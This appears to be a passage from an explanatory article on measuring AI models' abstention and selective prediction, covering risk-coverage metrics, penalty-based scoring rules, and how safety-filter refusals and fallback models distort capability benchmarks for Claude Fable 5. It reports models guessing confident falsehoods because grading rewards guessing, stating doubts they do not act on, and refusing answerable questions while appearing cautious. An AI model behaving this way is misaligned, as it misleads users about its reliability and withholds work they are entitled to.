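| 30% | wrong | 33% | right | 33% |
| 40% | right | 25% | right | 25% |
| 50% | wrong | 40% | right | 20% |
| 60% | right | 33% | right | 17% |
| 70% | wrong | 43% | right | 14% |
| 80% | wrong | 50% | right | 13% |
| 90% | right | 44% | wrong | 22% |
| 100% | right | 40% | wrong | 30% |

With a very high threshold, X releases only its most confident answer, which is right, so the risk is zero. As the threshold falls, X releases a second right answer and then a wrong one, and the risk rises to one in three. At full coverage, X releases all ten answers, and four are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the ten risks. It is 0.309 for X and 0.324 for Y, and lower is better.

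When answers have the same confidence score, their order is arbitrary but can change the area. Such ties are common when a language model rates its confidence in whole numbers from 1 to 10. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, uses the expected risk under a random ordering of the tied answers.

A single point on the curve can't rank the two systems, because the ranking changes with coverage. At 20 per cent coverage X makes no mistakes and Y is wrong half the time, but at 50 per cent X's risk is twice Y's. The area under the curve doesn't give the right ranking for every user either. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a system can have a good area because it does well at coverages of 50 to 70 per cent, yet be the worse choice at 80 per cent. The risk at the expected coverage is more useful to someone who already knows what share of the work the system will handle.

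### Two things in one number

A low area is weak evidence that a predictor's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because the area also depends on how often the predictor is right. If X had assigned its confidence at random, its expected risk would be 40 per cent at every coverage and its expected area 0.40. If it had given its four wrong answers the lowest confidence, the area would be 0.113. X's actual area of 0.309 is about a third of the way from random to perfect. But a predictor that gets nine questions out of ten right and assigns its confidence at random has an expected area of 0.10, which is lower than X's would be with a perfect ordering.

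The usual measure of the ordering alone is the failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, showed that it can be badly misleading when the predictors differ. They took an image classifier with 95.3 per cent accuracy on 10,000 test images and imagined versions that also got wrong some of the images it had classified correctly with the least confidence. Every such version is no better than the original at any threshold. Yet with 300 extra errors the AUROC rose from 93.7 to 98.1 per cent, because the new errors all had low confidence and were easy to separate from the right answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve got worse, as it should, and Ding and colleagues recommended it as the main measure.

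### The objections of Traub and colleagues

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is flawed too. They set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds. It should (1) reflect both the quality of the predictor and how well the confidence scores order its predictions, (2) improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same, (3) assess the ordering in a way that is easy to interpret, (4) work with any confidence score, and (5) work with any definition of error. By their assessment, AURC fails the second and third requirements, as does excess AURC, a popular variant that subtracts the area a perfect ordering would give.

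The trouble comes from the weight on confident errors. A wrong answer in first place counts towards the risk at every coverage, and at low coverage it has few other answers to dilute it. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight exactly. For a large test, AURC is the ordinary error rate with each error multiplied by

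−ln(1 − G),

where G is the share of answers whose confidence is no higher. The weights average 1, but an error at the median counts 0.69 times and an error at the 99th percentile 4.6 times.

X has the better (lower) AURC, even though Y is more accurate (70 per cent right against 60) and ranks its answers better by confidence (a failure AUROC of 0.67 against 0.54). Y's one confident mistake contributes 0.293 of its total AURC of 0.324, while its least confident mistake contributes 0.01.

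Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, which counts released errors as a share of all tasks:

generalized risk = (1/N) Σ eᵢ · 1[sᵢ ≥ τ] = c(τ) · R(τ).

At 10 per cent coverage, Y's generalized risk is 10 per cent, not 100. The area under this new curve, AUGRC, is 0.13 for Y and 0.21 for X, so the better system now comes out ahead. With accuracy written as a, the area has a simple form for large tests:

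AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

This is the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, both are wrong, or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. For Y and X the formula gives 0.115 and 0.19, slightly below the averages over ten coarse steps. Only the first of the two terms depends on the ordering, so an evaluator can also see how much of a poor score comes from the ordering.

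To test whether the change matters in practice, Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets. The change altered the top three methods on five of the six. Both sets of rankings were stable when they resampled the test images 500 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On one dataset, CIFAR-10, AURC gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ordering. The better method made 446 errors, but a few confident ones accounted for most of its penalty, and those images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC may therefore penalize a system heavily for errors in the labels.

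Not every study has switched to AUGRC. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps excess AURC because AUGRC gives less weight to risk at low coverage, which is the study's focus. The two measures also ranked its systems similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas. The malware study's focus on low coverage is reasonable. If a hospital will act only on the most confident tenth of a system's answers, it needs to know about confident errors, and Y would be a poor choice. AUGRC seems the better measure for comparing methods in general, but it can't replace the selective risk at the coverage a particular user has in mind.

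Neither area distinguishes a trivial error from a disastrous one if the evaluator marks answers only as right or wrong. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk at every coverage even when one makes more serious mistakes, and that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order from a measure that accounts for the seriousness of mistakes.

### Confidence in language models

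Researchers often judge a language model's confidence by its calibration. A calibrated model is right on about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives 80 per cent confidence. Chow's rule needs calibrated confidence because it weighs the chance of an error against the penalty for abstaining, while a risk-coverage curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. A model that gives 60 per cent confidence to every answer and is right on 60 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to hold back.

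Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, found that the training reward that gave the best calibration did not give the best AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better). They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with three different rewards on questions that require combining several facts. With a reward for correctness alone, its average stated confidence was 100 per cent when it was right and 98 per cent when it was wrong, on questions that all three versions got right or all three got wrong. Adding a reward for calibration cut the average calibration error to 0.05 and the AURC from 0.56 to 0.51. A reward based on AURC left a calibration error of 0.24 but reached an AURC of 0.44. On the most confident tenth of its answers, the version trained on AURC was right 66 per cent of the time, against 53.5 per cent for the version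 trained on calibration.

Those gains don't make the model dependable. Luo and colleagues also set a target of 75 per cent accuracy on medical examination questions. All three versions scored between 57 and 59 per cent when they answered every question. The version trained on AURC met the target but answered only 3 per cent of the questions.

### Forced and optional answers compared

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models choose when they can abstain. The full study covers 12 models and 38 tasks, but the abstention experiment uses the harder tasks and reports results for six models: GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks include factual questions from AA-Omniscience, a hallucination test; mathematics and science from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions;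 and tests of causal, moral, multilingual and social reasoning.

Each model worked under six conditions. In the forced condition, it had to answer everything. In the baseline condition, it could answer or output the word ABSTAIN, and the prompt described both as valid. In three more conditions, the model first rated one of three things from 1 to 10: its confidence, the effort it would need, or its ability to solve the task. In the sixth, it gave all three ratings. No condition specified a penalty for a wrong answer, so the models had to set their own thresholds for abstaining.

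With all three ratings, GPT 5.2 mini's accuracy on the hallucination test rose from 0.223 when it was forced to answer to 0.446 on the questions it chose to answer. On the mathematics test, it rose only from 0.132 to 0.152. The model also declined far more of the factual questions in the hallucination test, which by itself leaves more room for accuracy to rise. To account for this, we can use the forced score to solve the earlier formula for q, the success rate on the declined questions. The last column below gives q for the three models that abstained most.

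| Model and test | Forced accuracy | Share declined | Accuracy on answered | Implied accuracy on declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini, hallucination | 22.3% | 54.7% | 44.6% | 4% |
| GPT 5.2 mini, mathematics | 13.2% | 26.2% | 15.2% | 8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, hallucination | 21.7% | 65.2% | 49.4% | 7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mathematics | 4.1% | 48.6% | 2.0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, hallucination | 21.8% | 64.6% | 44.2% | 10% |
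| DeepSeek V3.2, mathematics | 11.8% | 35.9% | 16.4% | 4% |

GPT 5.2 mini was about twelve times as likely to be right on a factual question it answered as on one it declined. In mathematics it was twice as likely. Comparing the model with perfect abstention also allows for the difference in coverage. If it would have got every declined question wrong, its accuracy would have reached 49 per cent on the factual questions and 18 per cent on the mathematics. It achieved about 83 per cent of the possible gain on the factual questions and about 43 per cent on the mathematics. This model therefore chose which questions to decline better on factual questions than in mathematics, but the difference was smaller than the raw figures suggest.

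A likely explanation is that a model can often detect whether it has a fact before it answers, whereas a flaw in a long derivation may become apparent only during the work, if at all. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found, consistent with this explanation, that when the 12 models rated themselves after answering, their ratings predicted failure better on recall and recognition tasks than on multi-step reasoning tasks.

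The pattern does not hold for every model. In both domains, DeepSeek V3.2 was between four and five times as likely to be right on questions it answered as on those it declined, so it chose about as well in mathematics as on facts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse on the mathematics problems it answered than on those it declined, but it solved so few that a handful of questions could account for the reversal. Evaluators therefore need a forced run for each model and domain, rather than assuming that language models in general know their limits on facts but not in mathematics.

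Coverage also depended heavily on the prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet declined 0.6 per cent of the mathematics questions when the prompt only offered the option and 67 per cent when it also had to rate the effort required. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 4.1 to 3.1 per cent. Gemini 3.0 Flash abstained on at most 0.4 per cent of the factual questions whenever it had to rate itself, although it got 43 per cent of them wrong when forced to answer. Its ratings contained useful information that its abstentions did not reflect, so a test that recorded only abstentions would have missed it. Sorting all its answers by expected effort gave an average accuracy of 0.719 across coverages, compared with about 0.52 for a random order.

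*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) measured accuracy on declined questions by making the model answer them. The model, Qwen3-8B, searched for documents and could decline if they didn't contain the answer. It was right on 53.8 per cent of the questions it chose to answer and 10.9 per cent of those it had declined.

### Declining for other reasons

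The theory above assumes that a system declines because it is unsure, and that a single confidence score determines which answers it releases. Even ordinary abstentions don't always fit this assumption. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model declined 147 of 784 factual questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got two thirds of them wrong and its average confidence was lowest on them, by a slim margin. The model seems to have responded to the apparent date of the question rather than to its own uncertainty. This is why *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes the topic and type of question as well as confidence when it tests what leads a model to abstain.

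Refusals and filter blocks don't fit the theory, because they depend on the content of a request and not on the model's confidence. A blocked task may have no confidence score, and so no place in the ranking. If a filter blocks 40 tasks out of 100, the curve stops at 60 per cent coverage, and lowering the confidence threshold won't extend it. The evaluator again has missing data and can only put bounds on accuracy across all 100 tasks. An evaluator who completes the curve by treating the blocks as the least confident answers is assuming that the model would have done worst on the blocked tasks.

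## Scoring rules that put a price on abstaining

Bhattacharyya and colleagues let their models abstain but did not tell them the penalty for a wrong answer. Chow's rule needs that penalty to set a threshold for abstaining. Every scoring rule sets a threshold, including the percentage of correct answers that most benchmarks report.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability P of being right, guessing earns P points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever P is above zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. In Chow's terms,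 these benchmarks penalize abstaining as much as a mistake, so the threshold for answering is zero.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores, and training a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing usually lowers those scores. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The marking guide assigns 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so even there an invented answer may score higher than an honest "I don't know".

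Their clearest example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong, no scoring rule stated | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Unanswered, no scoring rule stated | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right, when told always to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

On the usual measure, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. The usual measure therefore ranked the two models' knowledge in the wrong order.

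### A penalty that sets a threshold

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points, a right one still earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. Answering then has an expected score of

P − (1 − P)L,

which is positive when P > L/(1 + L). An evaluator who wants models to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds some threshold t can set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t).

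For t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point. A model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and should give it. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and the same model expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80 per cent it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer again. The penalty climbs steeply after that, to 9 points at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work, called t a confidence target. (It gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

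The evaluator can create the same incentive by awarding t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version. Both are Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − t for declining.

The American SAT penalized wrong answers for years, and some Indian entrance exams have done the same. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the penalty in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust how readily it abstains, and different models will score best under different penalties. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model could in principle score best at every setting, because it can guess when t = 0 and abstain unless it is very confident when t = 0.9. They propose adding such rules to the main benchmarks because few people look at separate hallucination tests.

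To see whether this changes what developers have reason to adopt, they tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With no scoring rule stated, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised all four models' scores.

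### The AA-Omniscience index

The best-known score of this kind comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, which models answer without search or other tools. A grading model sorts the answers into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. (Here c and p are counts, not the coverage and accuracy of earlier sections.) The index is

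100(c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so t is 0.5. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but Jackson and colleagues mention no figure for the penalty when describing them.

Two hypothetical models, G and H, have the same knowledge. Each is certain to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and has a 20 per cent chance of getting each of the other 60 right. Both can tell the two groups apart, but G answers all 100 questions while H abstains on the uncertain 60.

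| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 48 | 0 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 52% | 40% |
| Index | 4 | 40 |
| Forced-attempt score | 52% | 52% |

G scores 12 points higher than H on accuracy but 36 points lower on the index, although the two have the same knowledge. Abstaining does not always give the higher index. If a guess on each of the 60 harder questions had a 60 per cent chance of being right, G would get 76 right and 24 wrong overall, for an index of 52, and H would still have 40.

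At the test's launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. It got 36 per cent of the questions right, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 each got 39 per cent but lost more through wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, but they say no real model came close to doing so, since the lowest attempt rate was 42 per cent.

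Leading models now score far higher. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, so its index implies that it answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. Carbon's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, is 11 per cent. Combined with its index, this implies that it answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly.

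Carbon's lead therefore depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would win by 68 to 59, and the two would tie at a penalty of roughly half a point. At a penalty of 3, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. These results can't show which model knows more, because Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37 per cent of the questions. If it guessed a quarter of those correctly, it would match Fable 5.1's accuracy.

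A model can improve its hallucination rate even more easily by abstaining. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listing for the previous version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent.

### Whether models respond to the price

Recalculating scores at another penalty assumes that the models would have given the same answers. Models that adjust to a stated penalty would answer differently, and an open rubric is meant to test whether they adjust.

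In tests by Kalai and colleagues, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Telling the models about a penalty of 1 also raised their scores under that penalty, from 5 to 18 points out of 100 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining everything.

A little algebra shows what a negative score means. With coverage and accuracy on attempted tasks as before,

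penalised score = coverage × (accuracy on attempted tasks − t)/(1 − t).

A score below zero at t = 0.75 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers given were right. The score alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the threshold or applied it to an inflated estimate of its chances of being right.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried to separate them by also asking models for their confidence. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond and the school mathematics test GSM8K, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which went up to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure. Yet abstention and stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether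 to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence after the fact. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the results of all ten models. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. So the models had reported doubts that they did not act on. But none of the ten rose above zero, the score for declining every question, so much of the improvement may have come just from answering fewer questions. Overconfidence was also part of the problem, with Gemini 3 Flash stating an average confidence of 89 per cent, far above its accuracy. Wang and colleagues also point out that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever estimate it really uses.

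*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) is the most careful test so far. It covers 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from different stages of training. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below t and that abstaining earns t. On 500 factual questions, Moon varied t and, separately, whether the prompt included a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

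| Average share of questions declined | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line more than quadrupled abstention at t = 0.75, while the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, raising the threshold even reduced abstention slightly. An evaluator who had tested only one threshold, with the line included, might have concluded from the 91 per cent abstention that the models were following the rule. Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, abstention was 24 per cent when the rule was stated as point penalties, and 35 and 10 per cent with two paraphrases. It was 55 per cent when the prompt simply permitted abstaining and gave no threshold.

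A model that gave itself less than an even chance of answering correctly on nearly every question would be right to decline nearly all of them at all three thresholds. Such a model would be badly underconfident, but this could explain much of the flat abstention in the lower row of the table. It can't explain the upper row, because no fixed set of beliefs justifies answering more when mistakes are penalised more heavily. Moon tracked individual questions over five thresholds and found that one version declined at a lower threshold and answered at a higher one on 40 per cent of them. The average was 13.5 per cent. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the stated threshold might have changed the model's beliefs.

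Moon also ran a test in which the model didn't have to estimate its own chance of being correct. The model saw its earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, and only had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two models had to judge their own chances, with the "I abstain" line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

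These studies don't show that current leading models ignore the scoring rule. Moon tested no model above 32 billion parameters, and the models that Wang and colleagues used are now a generation or more old. The stronger models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the rule, though too little. Wording may explain some of the difference, since their prompt stated the threshold, while a model given only a penalty has to work it out. An evaluator should check how a new model responds by running the test at several thresholds and seeing whether coverage falls as t rises.

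### Training and outside thresholds

If models don't follow a stated threshold by default, developers might train them to. Moon tried this with OLMo 3 7B, using examples in which the right decision depended on whether the threshold was 0.5 or 0.9. The trained model answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, a threshold not used in training, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, the model answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should: 64 per cent at 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5 and 5 per cent at 0.75. But asking it to reply in a few words raised the share answered at 0.75 to 93 per cent, so it had evidently learned to respond to the form of the prompt as well as the threshold.

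In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared two approaches on Qwen3-14B in October. One was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is the same penalty rule multiplied by 1 − t. They trained the model at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. No change they tried to the training consistently improved the results.

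The other approach trained a separate selector to estimate how likely each answer was to be right, without changing the answering model. The system released an answer only if that estimate exceeded t. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Terven and colleagues compared the selector with a simpler filter based on the original model's own estimate. The selector raised coverage from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent and reduced the share of released answers that were wrong from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. Improving both means that the selector was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, it still beat the filter but did worse than declining every question.

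Moon's outside filter had a similar weakness. When Moon tuned it on TriviaQA and applied it to questions from another dataset at t = 0.75, it too scored lower than declining every question would have. Because software enforces an outside threshold, coverage is guaranteed not to rise as t rises, but the estimates the threshold relies on may not carry over to new questions. The score also belongs to the combined system, so it is weak evidence of whether the model itself can adjust to t when deciding what to answer.

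### What a penalised score measures

When a model ignores the penalty for wrong answers, its coverage and accuracy stay the same at every threshold. The evaluator could then calculate every penalised score from a single run, and raising the penalty would only put more weight on the same mistakes. The score would reflect the model's knowledge, its skill in choosing which questions to answer and its fixed tendency to answer or abstain.

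A model's habit of declining can easily dominate its score. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini would score −5 and −56 on SimpleQA under a penalty of 1, even though their accuracy differs by less than 2 points when both have to guess. If GPT-5-mini had declined just as often but picked the questions at random, it would have been right on about 22 per cent of the questions it answered and scored about −21. So roughly 35 points of its 51-point lead come from answering less often, 16 from choosing well which questions to answer, and almost none from knowing more.

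Users may have no reason to care about this breakdown. Jackson and colleagues say that their index reflects a model's expected usefulness in practice. If a wrong answer does a user as much harm as a right one does good, the index is the average benefit per question, whether the model abstained through good judgment or indiscriminately. Penalised scores can therefore reasonably be defended as measures of delivered performance, but they don't measure capability, because a model that declined everything would score zero however much it knew.

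Even as a measure of usefulness, the score depends on the penalty and the prompt. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift, so no single penalty suits every use. They also concede that real users rarely state a threshold. In Moon's experiment, adding one line to the prompt raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent, so a score obtained with the evaluator's prompt may poorly predict how useful a model will be in a product that uses a different prompt.

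A simple remedy for the first problem is to publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can weight them as they choose. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes that benchmarks score the three outcomes separately and report how often models abstain. Ravikumar would exclude safety refusals, because they would distort a measure of capability. If they were included, a penalised score would give a refusal the same zero as an honest admission of ignorance, and a model that refused questions it could have answered would look merely cautious.

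## Refusals, filters and fallback models in capability benchmarks

To keep refusals out of a score, an evaluator must know which tasks ended in a refusal and which model handled the others. Both were hard to determine for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Filters blocked some requests, and in some settings a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled them instead. Several published scores for Fable 5 therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

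### The route of a flagged request

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights, or trained parameters, as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use. Fable 5 adds classifiers that react to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs).

Suppose a tester sends a question about viral genetics through Anthropic's programming interface, the Messages API, and a classifier flags it. By default, the tester gets no answer, only a response that lists a refusal as the reason for stopping and includes a category. The tester can then count the question as a failure, send it to another model, or turn on an option that has Anthropic's servers send flagged requests to a fallback model and record the fallback in the response.

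The same question may come up during a task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 was automatic there, and that Claude Code recorded it in a separate log event, not in the text of the answer. An evaluator who saved only the finished work would have credited Fable 5 with whatever Opus 4.8 had done.

This difference between interfaces confused at least one group of testers. According to the system card, the API has no fallback unless the tester asks for one. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* logged 1,945 refusals through the API, all of which named Fable 5 as the model, as expected without a fallback. The study instead presents this as a conflict with Anthropic's release documentation, which describes a fallback to Opus 4.8.

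### How three testers counted

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release with the fallback to Opus 4.8 on, and counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. Opus 4.8 answered about 8 per cent of the tasks, mostly scientific questions. Fable 5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's composite of ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9.

Blending probably made little difference to some of these results. Fable 5 scored 53 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, with Opus 4.8 taking over 9 per cent of the questions. Opus 4.8 scored at most 46 per cent on the full test. If it scored 46 per cent on the questions it took over, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 solved about 54 per cent of the questions it answered alone.

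Vals AI, another testing company, also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the API refused many requests, especially on biology and cyber security. The company published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. This lowered Fable 5's score on the company's overall index only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. On the science test GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, and its rank from second to 94th.

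Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and used the logs to separate the tasks that Fable 5 had done alone from those in which Opus 4.8 had taken part. It published a pass rate for each group and a composite. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days.

### What a pair of scores determines

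Vals AI gives two GPQA Diamond scores for Fable 5, one with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and one with refusals counted as failures. If both scores come from the same run, subtracting the second from the first gives the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, which is 37.6 per cent.

The two figures don't reveal how many questions Fable 5 refused in total. After the fallback, 6.8 per cent of the answers were still wrong, and either model could have given them. The refused share s therefore satisfies

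B − F ≤ s ≤ 1 − F,

which puts it between 37.6 and 44.4 per cent. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it attempted is F/(1 − s), so it lies between 89.1 and 100 per cent. Publishing the number of refusals would have settled both quantities. The forced-attempt score would still have been anywhere from 56 to 100 per cent.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, along with the number of tasks they assisted, which was missing for the previous version. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets tasks for coding agents, the score was 85.02 per cent with the fallbacks and 79.03 per cent with assisted tasks counted as failures. The 267 "tasks" reported are evidently three runs of each of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The percentages correspond to 227 and 211 passes, and a fallback assisted 23 runs. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 211 of the 244 runs without fallback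 assistance, or 86.5 per cent.

| | GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with fallback | 93.2% | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Score with assisted tasks as failures | 55.6% | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Share assisted | 37.6–44.4% | 8.6% | 74.4% |
| Success rate without assistance | 89.1–100% | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| Success rate with assistance | 84.7–100% | 69.6% | 16.4% |
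| Worst-case bounds on Fable's forced-attempt score | 55.6–100% | 79.0–87.6% | 10.7–85.1% |

For Terminal-Bench, the bounds are narrow enough to be useful. On SRE Bench (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), a fallback model assisted on 195 of 262 tasks, so the bounds cover most of the scale.

The low success rate of the assisted tasks on SRE Bench could mean that the flagged tasks were harder, that the fallback models were weaker, or that the switch disrupted work already under way. An evaluator could begin to separate these explanations by running Opus 5 alone on the same 195 tasks. If it did much better alone, the switch would be the likely cause.

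### The denominators in Agents' Last Exam

The figures for Agents' Last Exam look inconsistent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports pass rates of 22.8 per cent on the tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6 per cent on those diverted to Opus 4.8, with a composite of 22.0. If the composite is an average over both groups, the diverted share must be

(22.8 − 22.0)/(22.8 − 17.6) = 15 per cent.

Yet the article puts that share at about 35 per cent. Rounding is too small to account for the difference.

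*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of 152 tasks. The article's three percentages fit a split in which Fable 5 did 101 tasks alone and the other 51 were diverted. Passing 23 of the 101 would give 22.8 per cent, and passing 9 of the 51 would give 17.6 per cent. The article also compares Fable 5's 22.8 per cent with 23.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, which matches 24 passes in 101 tasks. These counts are inferred from the percentages, and if they are right, 34 per cent of the tasks were diverted.

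The published composite of 22.0 per cent is then the figure that doesn't fit, because 32 passes in 152 tasks make 21.1 per cent, a difference of about one and a half tasks. Sun and colleagues ran some tasks more than once, and if the composite averages repeated runs while the split counts only one run of each task, 33.5 passes would give 22.0 per cent. Anyone who trusted the composite and worked backwards from it would have concluded that Opus 4.8 did less than half the work it actually did.

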